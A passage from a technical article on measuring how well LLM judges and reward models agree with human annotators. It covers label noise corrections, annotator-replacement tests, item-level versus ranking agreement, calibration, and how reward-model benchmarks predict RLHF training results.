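| Zhu and colleagues, overall preference | Not allowed | Krippendorff's alpha about 0.19 |
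| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Kept | Cohen's kappa 0.22 |

Ties explain much of the spread. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a preference for one answer, so dropping ties removes most of them. A model's score that excludes ties is therefore comparable only with a human agreement figure that also excludes them.

Human agreement also depends on the subject and on the gap in quality between the two answers. For the experts in Lv and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.50 on reports about law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries from the same dataset, with votes of 11 to 11 and 22 to 0. Agreement will tend to be low wherever a benchmark compares closely matched models, and such comparisons are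 common. Lee found win rates between 40% and 60% for 17.6% of the chatbot pairs with at least 200 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, and for 41% of comparisons on a similar site for code.

Some published figures are much higher because dataset developers removed disagreement before measuring agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the developers kept only the three annotations that agreed most, out of up to five, and had people review them. Wang and colleagues, who also kept only the three closest judgments, report 0.890 after discarding pairs on which those three differed by more than two points.

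This kind of selection can produce agreement even when the labels are random. If five people choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always make the same choice, so keeping the three who agree most gives perfect agreement. A six-point scale reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The 0.890 measures the consistency of the released labels, and two new annotators would probably agree less.

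### How label errors lower a score

Suppose that every pair has a correct answer, and the two answers appear in balanced random order. A model picks the correct one with probability p, an annotator picks it with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If their errors are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time and an annotator who is right 80% of the time agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of two-way comparisons. Two such annotators agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The model's measured accuracy is therefore 16 points below its true accuracy, even though it agrees with the annotator more often than a second annotator would.

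The relationship is simpler in terms of kappa, which for balanced pairs is 2 × agreement − 1:

κ(model, human) = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

κ(human, human) = (2q − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36

The square root of the human–human kappa therefore recovers the annotators' share of the first product. Dividing by it removes the effect of their errors:

0.48 / √0.36 = 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8

A corrected kappa of 0.8 corresponds to a true model accuracy of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90%. The correction requires knowing how often two annotators agree, but not which labels are wrong.

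Human–human agreement is therefore not a ceiling for a model. A perfect model would match 80% of these labels, although two annotators agree on only 68%. Lv and colleagues nevertheless call their experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on their data. Their test labels are majority votes of three experts, which contain fewer errors than single votes. If all pairs are equally difficult, 71.4% agreement implies that each expert is right about 83% of the time and the majority about 92%, so a perfect model would score about 92%.

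The bound of 71.4% is correct only in the opposite extreme, where 43% of pairs are obvious to everyone and the other 57% are toss-ups. On a toss-up even the majority vote is random, so the best possible score is 43% plus half of 57%. The true ceiling must lie between 71.4% and 92%. Lv and colleagues' best model scored 65.7%, which is 73% of the way from guessing to the lower ceiling and 37% of the way to the higher one. Their conclusion that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs assumes the lower ceiling.

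In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. If annotators made independent errors on equally difficult pairs, agreement would rise to about 78%, whereas if the pairs were a mixture of obvious ones and toss-ups, it would not rise at all. Majority voting evidently removed real errors, although these percentages are uncertain by a few points. But pairs do differ in difficulty. If 22 people were each right 80% of the time, they would split 11 to 11 on only about one pair in 800.

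### Shared biases

The correction fails when the model and the annotators tend to make the same mistakes. In the example, where errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of pairs. Suppose both overrate long answers, and this raises the figure to 4% while their individual accuracies stay at 90% and 80%. Agreement rises to 78% and kappa to 0.56. The corrected kappa is 0.93, which implies an accuracy of 97% for a model that is actually right 90% of the time. If both were wrong on 6% of pairs, the corrected kappa would be 1.07, which is impossible. The corrected kappa reveals the problem only when it exceeds 1, because an inflated value below 1 looks normal.

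Errors that the annotators share only with each other have the opposite effect. If two annotators were both wrong on 8% of pairs instead of 4%, their kappa would be 0.52 and the correction would put the same model at 83%.

Length is a plausible source of shared error. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* describes a test on 23 answers that contained numbered lists. The researchers put a reworded copy of each list in front of the original, which added no information. All the judges tested sometimes preferred the padded answer, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others. A judge with this weakness will agree especially well with annotators who share it.

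The correction would turn GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans in that work into an accuracy of about 94%, which is probably too high. The 85% leaves out pairs on which GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, and GPT-4 may also have shared some of the annotators' biases. There is some evidence that part of the disagreement was human error. When people saw a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, although a fluent explanation can also persuade people who were right the first time.

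### One annotator, a majority or only unanimous items

An evaluator with several labels per item has to decide what the model should match. The table continues the example with a model that is right 90% of the time. The last column shows a person who is right 80% of the time and was not one of the original annotators.

| Reference label | Model's agreement | Another person's agreement |
|---|---|---|
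| One annotator | 74% | 68% |
| Majority of three | 82% | 74% |
| Only pairs on which all three agree | 89% | 79% |

The same model scores 15 points higher in the last row than in the first. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which kind of label it used.

Using one annotator per item costs the least. If the annotators' errors are independent, they lower every model's expected score but leave the models in the right order.

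A majority vote removes many random errors, but it can hide disagreement about the task itself. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) used the majority vote of five experts as the reference for judges of a chemistry assistant, breaking ties by taking the lowest score. Fleiss' kappa among the experts was 0.63 on whether an answer was complete, but far lower on whether the assistant had stayed within its intended scope. On scope, one expert marked 1 of 30 outputs as below target, and another marked 13. The experts had clearly read the instructions differently, and the majority label mostly reflected the lenient reading. Granqvist and colleagues therefore treat scope as the least reliable of the four criteria they tested.

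**Keeping only unanimous items** raises scores more in practice than in the table, because pairs that people agree on also tend to be easier for the model. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues took their 576 unanimous pairs from a pool of 1,325 that at least two clinicians had reviewed. Their LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, matched the clinicians' verdict on 77.1% of the unanimous pairs, with a kappa of 0.60. On the full pool, it matched the most common verdict 61.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.36.

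The first result measures how well the judge recognises a clear preference, and the second is closer to a measure of how it will do on ordinary pairs. Unanimity is also weak evidence that a preference is clear when there are few votes. For 402 of the 576 pairs, it means that two clinicians agreed, and some of those agreements will have happened by chance.

Filtering the training data for agreement can make a reward model less accurate. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each and tested them on 1,267 randomly chosen ones. The model trained on the most disputed comparisons was clearly the worst. The most accurate model was trained on a mixture of agreement levels rather than on the comparisons with the highest agreement. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that a model learns only superficial differences from easy comparisons.

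Keeping only the most disputed items lowers a test score. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the rank correlation between human scores and those of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B was 0.25 on 500 comparisons, but 0.11 on the 65% of them with the most human disagreement. Part of this drop would occur with any model, because the average human scores of disputed pairs are close to the middle of the scale, which leaves less variation to predict.

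**Scoring against each annotator in turn** keeps all the labels. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* compares each judge with all 600 annotations, five for each of 120 pairs. No judge can reach 100% this way, because when annotators split three to two on a pair, the best possible verdict matches only 60% of them. The score should therefore be reported alongside the agreement among annotators, which depends on who is included. The researchers started with six annotators and excluded one, whose agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the remaining five. This raised the human baseline, and the excluded annotator may have been careless or may have had an unusual but consistent point of view.

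### Tests of whether a model can replace an annotator

If errors are independent, a judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other makes about as many errors as one expert does. Many papers therefore report the judge's agreement with experts alongside the experts' agreement with each other. *PRBench* (2025) had two experts and several LLM judges decide whether answers to 101 professional tasks met written criteria. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589 and a macro F1 of 0.813. The judge o4-mini agreed with the two experts at an average kappa of 0.603 and macro F1 of 0.801. Its kappa is slightly higher and its macro F1 slightly lower, so these results show at most that it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other.

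A fair comparison scores the judge and the human against the same reference label. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared each clinician's review with the most common verdict among the other clinicians who had reviewed the pair, and compared the judge with that verdict too. Kappa was 0.309 for a clinician and 0.361 for the judge. Comparing the judge's 0.361 with the kappa of 0.223 between two individual clinicians would have exaggerated the judge's lead, because a verdict shared by several clinicians is easier to match. The judge did better than the clinicians on pairs involving six of the eight language models, and worse on pairs involving Llama-3.3-70B or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

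Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, turned the comparison into a test with a pass mark. Three annotators and 54 LLM judges scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, using 0 for a failure, 0.5 for a partial match and 1 for a full match. The average kappa between two humans was 0.801. A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 did. Each of these then joined the three humans in a group of four raters, and received a score of

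z = (judge's mean κ with the humans − mean κ among the humans) / standard deviation of κ among the humans

Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. They found 23 human-like judges and 4 super-consistent ones. They suggest that super-consistent judges may be either more reliable than people or too simple in how they judge. Random label errors can explain the first possibility, since a judge that makes fewer of them than a person does will agree with people more than people agree with one another.

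The standard deviation is the weak point of this test because it comes from only three human pairs. If a judge has a kappa of 0.77 and the human pairs have values of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, z is −1.8 and the judge fails. If the human values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the mean is the same, but z is −0.4 and the judge counts as human-like. The test is therefore easier to pass when agreement varies more between human pairs. A larger sample of answers would not fix this, because z measures the judge's distance from the humans and does not account for sampling error.

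*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test that accounts for sampling error. The test needs at least three annotators and typically 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, for each item, whether the LLM or the omitted annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. If they tie, both get credit.

Suppose that on 100 items the LLM does better on 15, the annotator does better on 20, and they are level on 65. The LLM is then at least as good on 80% of items and the annotator on 85%. The test asks whether the data rule out a gap as large as ε, an allowance for the fact that human labels cost more:

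t = (0.85 − 0.80 − ε) / standard error

The standard error here is about 0.059. The LLM beats this annotator with ε = 0.2 (t = −2.5) but not with ε = 0.1 (t = −0.8). The evaluator repeats the test for every annotator and corrects for the number of tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues used an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. An LLM can therefore "beat" an expert while agreeing with the other experts somewhat less often than that expert does. A pass means the LLM is good enough given its lower cost, and the user has to decide whether a gap of up to 20 points is acceptable.

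Six language models were tested this way on ten datasets. GPT-4o beat all four annotators of a dataset on how articles frame climate change, and three of the four experts who assessed emotional support for queer teenagers. On comparisons of MT-Bench conversations, none of the six models beat any of the three experts when given a basic prompt, although GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time and two experts agreed on 66%. This does not prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts. With only about two annotators per item, leaving one out reduces the reference to a single noisy label, which makes it hard to show an advantage for anyone. Noisy annotators therefore make this test harder to pass, while uneven ones can make Han and colleagues' test easier.

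### Error and difference of taste

The correction for label errors and the tests for replacing an annotator both assume that people who disagree with the majority are mistaken. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority verdict, and they propose a modified version for subjective tasks in which minority opinions deserve weight.

Suppose 70% of users always prefer the shorter of two answers, 30% always prefer the longer one, and nobody makes an error. Two random users agree 58% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.16. A model that always picks the shorter answer agrees with 70% of labels, which gives a kappa of 0.40. The correction raises this to a perfect score, 0.40 / √0.16 = 1, even though the model is wrong every time for 30% of users.

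Asking the same people twice helps separate differences in taste from inconsistency in each person's choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated earlier comparisons after three days without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Differences in taste cannot explain the changed choices, since each person was compared only with themselves. For simple two-way choices, 68% is the agreement between two labels that are each right 80% of the time. Even a model that predicted a participant's settled preferences perfectly would then match only about 80% of the recorded choices. With so few comparisons, however, the 68% is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

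With data on how often people agree with themselves and with each other, an evaluator can estimate how much their tastes differ. If people repeat their own choices 90% of the time but agree with others 70% of the time, the two kappas are 0.8 and 0.4. Their ratio is 0.5, which means that the settled preferences of two people match on about 75% of pairs. Differences in taste therefore account for about 25 of the 30 percentage points of observed disagreement, and noise accounts for the other five.

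Agreement alone also doesn't show whether a model that disagrees with the experts is wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most advanced judge that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested, but it matched unanimous clinician verdicts least often, 65.5% of the time. It may have misjudged the answers, or it may have given more weight to qualities that the clinicians cared less about.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark whose paired answers are meant to differ only in how well they suit the user's taste. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a user with a list of personal criteria. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen answer that met the criteria and a rejected answer that deliberately avoided them. Five annotators rated the answers from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the chosen answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 in the three subject areas and the rejected ones about 1.5. On factuality,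 relevance and helpfulness, the chosen answers averaged 4.9 to 5.0 and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.7.

The highest accuracy any reward model reached in a subject area was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models struggle with personal preferences. But in the main test, the models saw only the question and the two answers, so they can't be expected to know an individual user's taste. One reason a model could still do better than 50% is that personal criteria partly overlap with what most people like, as Ma and colleagues point out. The small difference in general quality probably helped too, since the chosen answers about society and culture averaged 4.97 on helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30.

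The labels also come from written criteria rather than from users' choices, so the benchmark leaves out people's inconsistency when they repeat a comparison. The right human baseline for the 75.94% would be the accuracy of people who read the same two answers and know nothing about the user.

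## Agreement on single comparisons and agreement on rankings of models

A reward model can disagree with people on a large share of preference pairs and still rank language models almost exactly as people do. Accuracy and Cohen's kappa (κ) measure item-level agreement, which is agreement on single comparisons. Model-level agreement is the similarity between two rankings of language models, one based on the reward model's outputs and the other on human votes. High agreement at one level does not guarantee high agreement at the other, because averaging over comparisons removes some types of error but not others.

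### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose people prefer language model A's answer to language model B's on 60% of prompts. An LLM judge matches the human preference on 70% of pairs, and its errors are random, so they are equally likely whichever model won. The judge will then prefer A on

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.54

of prompts. A's lead over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 4, but A still comes first. With 100 prompts, the judge would rank the two models correctly about 80% of the time, and with 1,000 prompts more than 99% of the time.

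A second judge is right on 85% of pairs, but all its errors favour B. It prefers A on only 60 − 15 = 45% of prompts, so it ranks B first. Adding prompts makes this wrong ranking look more certain. The second judge is therefore better than the first at labelling single pairs but worse at ranking the two models.

### Eight judges on LMArena votes

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on votes from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Eight LLM judges each assessed about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 language models. They saw each pair in both orders and graded both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity. The answer with the higher average grade won, but if the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

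The table shows five of the eight judges. Rank correlation here is Spearman's, the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks, where 1 means the two orders are identical.

| Judge | Three-way agreement | κ | Agreement when both picked a winner | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% | 0.15 | 73.0% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2% | 0.16 | 77.5% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.2% | 0.18 | 74.2% | 0.94 |
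| Qwen3.5-27B | 47.3% | 0.23 | 74.5% | 0.97 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 48.5% | 0.23 | 76.2% | 0.98 |

Across the eight judges, three-way agreement ranged from 43.8% to 48.5% and κ from 0.15 to 0.23. Users called about 40% of pairs ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have done nearly as well on three-way agreement. When both the user and the judge picked a winner, they agreed on 71.9% to 77.5% of pairs. The rank correlation between the judges' rankings of models and the human leaderboard was between 0.87 and 0.98.

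Item-level agreement poorly predicted which judge ranked models best. Qwen3-32B had the second-lowest κ, but its rank correlation matched that of Qwen3.5-27B, which had the highest. Ties partly explain this, since Qwen3-32B agreed with users more often than any other judge did when both picked a winner.

### The right order with the wrong distances

Leaderboards also show how far apart models are, usually on the Elo scale, which is the Bradley–Terry scale in units where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Elo ratings from the judges differed from the human ones by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge, with a mean of 45.9 over the eight judges. An error of that size would predict a 57% to 43% split between two evenly matched models.

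Judges systematically rated strong models too high and weak models too low, which widened the gaps between models without much changing their order. Random errors should have narrowed the gaps, as in the first example. But human votes are noisy too, and users often split on two answers of similar quality. A judge may instead grade the stronger model's answer slightly higher on prompt after prompt, and each small lead then counts as a full win.

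Gera, Boni and colleagues (*JuStRank*, 2024) found similar behaviour when they used 48 judges, including eight numerical reward models, to rank 63 systems. Where people preferred one system about 80% of the time, a judge based on Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call such judges decisive and offer two explanations: human votes come from many people with different tastes, which pulls win rates towards 50%, and judges may rely on superficial signs that an answer comes from a strong system. More decisive judges tended to rank systems better (a correlation of 0.55), so exaggerating the gaps between systems is not necessarily a problem if only their order matters.

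Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching to converting grades into wins and losses, which counts a win by 8 to 2 the same as a win by 9 to 8. The median grade difference was only about 0.6 points when both models came from the top quarter of the leaderboard, compared with 1.5 when one came from the top quarter and the other from the bottom quarter.

Their remedy is to replace each win or loss with a probability. If s is the grade difference, the probability that a person prefers the first answer is

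P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

where β is a positive number fitted to human votes. To avoid giving away the answer, Kargi and Salinas fitted it without any votes on the model whose rating they were estimating.

Suppose a judge grades model A's answer one point higher than B's on 75% of prompts and one point lower on the other 25%. If each comparison counts as a full win or loss, A leads by 191 Elo points. With β = 0.5, a one-point difference means that 62.2% of people would prefer the higher-graded answer. A's expected win rate is then 0.75 × 0.622 + 0.25 × 0.378 = 0.561, a lead of about 43 points.

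This change cut the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 points. Each judge improved by 39% to 73%, while rank correlations changed by at most 0.012. The method can also give a range for a new model's human rating without any votes on that model. For ranges meant to contain the rating 90% of the time, the typical width fell from 132–261 points to 74–143, depending on the judge.

### Calibration

The probabilities above are useful only if they are calibrated. This means, for example, that people prefer the favoured answer in about 70% of the pairs where the reward model gives it a probability of 70%. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the evaluator groups pairs by predicted probability, finds the gap in each group between the average prediction and the share of pairs in which people preferred the favoured answer, and averages the gaps, weighted by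 group size.

For Qwen3-32B, this error was 0.14 with β = 1 and 0.03 with the fitted β of 0.50. A four-point grade difference implies a 98% chance that people agree with the judge if β = 1, and an 88% chance if β = 0.5. Across the eight judges, actual agreement was 53% for the smallest grade differences and 85% for differences above four points, counting only pairs where both the judge and people picked a winner.

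Calibration is separate from accuracy. Changing β only rescales the scores, so it leaves accuracy unchanged. A model that assigns 50% to every pair is perfectly calibrated if the answers are in random order, but it can't choose between the two answers. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), reflects both qualities. Always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25, and predicting every outcome correctly with complete certainty gives 0.

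Fitting probabilities does not fix the model rankings of a judge whose grade differences carry little information. On votes from a French site, it reduced the two Qwen judges' average rating errors from 62.4 to 49.7 points and from 82.9 to 47.8, but their rank correlations fell from 0.81 to 0.58 and from 0.85 to 0.66. Their β was only 0.13 to 0.14, which pulled all the ratings towards the middle, and this can reduce the average error even when the order gets worse. One of the judges, Qwen3-32B, had reversed its preference on 46.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places, a warning sign that a developer can check for without human votes.

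### When a different judge gives a different ranking

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested their preregistered prediction that judges would rank models much as people do despite low agreement on single comparisons. The prediction failed. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of answers from nine language models, and for each pair a person had voted for one of the two answers. The median κ was 0.22, similar to the values in the LMArena study, but the rankings were much less reliable.

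Han and Kim measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each had a τ of 0.89, which means they put two of the 36 pairs formed by nine models in the wrong order. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each had a τ of 0.67 (six pairs), and GPT-6 Luna had 0.17 (15 pairs). GPT-6 Luna also had by far the lowest κ, 0.05, so very low agreement on single comparisons was in fact a sign of a poor ranking here. It ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its results.

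Voters preferred one model by a sizeable margin in 23 of the 33 model pairs that Han and Kim sampled. On 22 of those 23 pairs, 25 verdicts from either Haiku or Flash-Lite were enough to identify the voters' preference reliably, while eight of those pairs needed 50 or more human votes. GPT-6 Luna failed to identify that preference on 16 of the 23, even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

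More verdicts did not help, probably because the judges were consistently biased. Compared with voters, GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's models 25 percentage points higher, and Flash-Lite scored models from Google, its own developer, 16 points higher. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, but the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. These differences show that the judges' preferences differ from the voters', but they don't show which side is right. With only nine models, every judge's τ was also compatible with random errors, so the rank correlations alone could not reveal the bias.

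The choice of language models may explain part of the contrast with the LMArena study, since nine popular models are harder to rank than 55 that range from weak to strong. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Progress Illusion* that a judge comparing every model with one fixed reference model may rank well only within a certain range of ability, even if its overall correlation is high.

Which pairs a judge gets wrong also matters. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that each agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs. The judges whose errors were spread evenly over all pairs recovered the human ranking much better than those whose errors were concentrated on pairs far apart in quality. This is because, in the Bradley–Terry model, reversing the verdict on two items that differ by Δ changes the log-likelihood by |Δ|. An error on a pair that differs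 by 3 therefore changes the log-likelihood 30 times as much as an error on a pair that differs by 0.1, but each counts as one error in accuracy and κ.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

When a reward model is used to train a policy, the final goal is a policy that people like, rather than either kind of agreement. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) tests which measures predict how much people like the trained policy. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts.

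The human-preference part contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, written by 20 language models to prompts in more than 121 languages. The correctness part uses 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 answers from the same language model, some right and some wrong. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right.

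PPE calculates seven measures on the first part and five on the second:

| Data | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | Accuracy | Agreement with the voter on each pair, leaving out ties |
| | Spearman and Kendall correlations (two measures) | Agreement with voters on the ranking of the 20 models |
| | Row-wise Pearson correlation | Whether each model's win rates against the others follow the human win rates |
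| | Separability | How many pairs of models the reward model can tell apart with confidence |
| | Confidence agreement | Whether its confident orderings match the human ones |
| | Brier score | The error in its probabilities that one model ranks above another |
| Correctness | Accuracy | How often a right answer scores above a wrong one |
| | AUC | How well scores, rescaled within each prompt, separate right from wrong answers |
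| | Maximum score | The best result of best-of-N sampling at any N up to 32 |
| | End score | The result at N = 32 |
| | Error against the ideal choice | The average squared gap between the selected answer and the best one available |

For the training experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all the answers. For each reward model, Frick and colleagues made preference pairs from its highest-scoring answer to a prompt and another answer picked at random. They trained a separate copy of the language model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the preferred answers without a reinforcement learning loop. Chatbot Arena users compared the nine resulting models and three models without this training in blind tests, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

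| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Spearman correlation (× 100) | Rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 93.2 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 90.5 | 1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 88.1 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 76.1 | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 76.4 | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 89.2 | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 86.0 | 1172 |
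| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 69.0 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 95.5 | 1173 |

The untrained policy had a rating of 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced a policy that users liked no better than the original.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the least accurate of the nine reward models on single pairs but ranked the 20 models best. Each model appears in about 1,600 pairs, so even a weak signal can emerge if the errors mostly cancel. InternLM2-7B-Reward was more accurate on pairs but worse at ranking, yet the policy trained with it scored 31 points higher. A baseline that prefers the longer answer was 59.8% accurate, better than three of the nine, but its rank correlation was only 33.5. Some models tend to write longer answers, so this consistent bias moves them up the ranking.

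### How well each measure predicted training results

Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted the policies' ratings, while the Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no relationship with them. Row-wise Pearson correlation, separability and confidence agreement fell in between. The correctness measures predicted the ratings less well than human-preference accuracy did, which makes sense because the ratings came from users' preferences. Accuracy and AUC did best among the correctness measures, and mathematics was the most informative subject. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the ratings.

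Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and the ratings. It rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit any category in which its reward model is weak. But they compared many ways of combining the categories on the same nine results, so the best correlation is probably too high.

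The table above also covers only nine reward models. The rating has a correlation of 0.71 with accuracy and −0.05 with rank correlation. The 95% interval for the correlation with accuracy runs from about 0.08 to 0.93, and that correlation drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which lead on both accuracy and rating. The experiment also covers only one starting model and one training method. Frick and colleagues caution that methods that generate new answers during training may need different qualities in a reward model.

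Even so, it makes sense that rank correlation fails here. Training uses the reward model to compare answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, not to judge which of two language models is better on average.

### Matching the measure to the use

A developer choosing a reward model for training or best-of-N sampling should first check how accurately it compares answers to the same prompt, preferably answers written by the policy that will be trained or sampled from. The developer should look at accuracy in the weakest categories as well as the average.

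For a leaderboard, rank correlation is more relevant, provided that the test includes models as closely matched as those the leaderboard will compare. The evaluator should also check for bias towards particular models. In the study by Gera and colleagues, judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to rank systems less accurately (a correlation of −0.56). Numerical reward models can also rank systems well. One with 8 billion parameters reached a τ of 0.82, against 0.83 for the best LLM judge. If readers will interpret the gaps between ratings, the evaluator also needs to check the rating error and calibration.

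When verdicts will be used as labels, only item-level agreement is a reliable measure of their quality. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme example from document search, where labels record whether a document is relevant to a query. One method in the paper combined 256 human judgments with a rule that marked every other document irrelevant. Agreement with the human labels was worse than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.34), but the resulting ranking of search systems had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking based on human labels.

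## Whether closer agreement with human labels makes a better reward model

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on preference pairs. They expect a model that agrees with people more often to produce a policy that people like better. That expectation depends on four premises:

1. The test pairs resemble the answers the policy will write.
2. Every misranked pair does equal harm.
3. Only the order of the scores matters.
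4. A correct verdict rests on the right grounds.

In a 2024 paper subtitled "Are we barking up the wrong tree?", Wen, Lou and colleagues examined whether accuracy benchmarks correlate with downstream performance. Later studies have tested the premises by using many reward models and comparing the results. In the experiment behind Preference Proxy Evaluations, users voted on the trained policies. The studies below scored the policies with benchmarks or other models, which is cheaper but a less direct test of what people like.

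### Test pairs and the policy's own answers

Malik and colleagues checked how well RewardBench 2 predicts results in best-of-N sampling and in training. For best-of-N sampling, the open language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the average result of its picks was 0.87. The Factuality domain was the best single predictor, and scores in the Math domain were especially informative about results in mathematics and coding.

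The correlation is this high partly because of the study's design. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes any correlation stronger. Malik and colleagues also chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

For the training experiment, Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

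| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own lineage, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three more of this kind, with poor scores | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the policy's lineage, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

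The nine reward models in the first row spanned 19 points on the benchmark but improved the trained policy by similar amounts, from 5.4 to 6.6 points. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores but improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Without the three poor models, benchmark score has a correlation of −0.72 with the training result, while its correlation with the best-of-N result is 0.66. The Llama-based models also scored highly on the original RewardBench and Preference Proxy Evaluations, so the problem is not specific to RewardBench 2.

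The Llama-based reward models are closely related to the policy, since Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share a base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues did not run PPO with reward models from more distant families, such as Qwen, because a reward model whose tokenizer differs from the policy's is complicated to use in training.

It is not obvious why the Llama-based models did so badly. They can evidently judge Tulu's answers, because they did better than all the others in best-of-N sampling, where they chose among answers from the same starting policy. The trouble may arise later in training, once the policy has shifted towards answers it rarely wrote at first. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built on, so a Llama-based reward model may push a Tulu policy towards an unfamiliar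 style.

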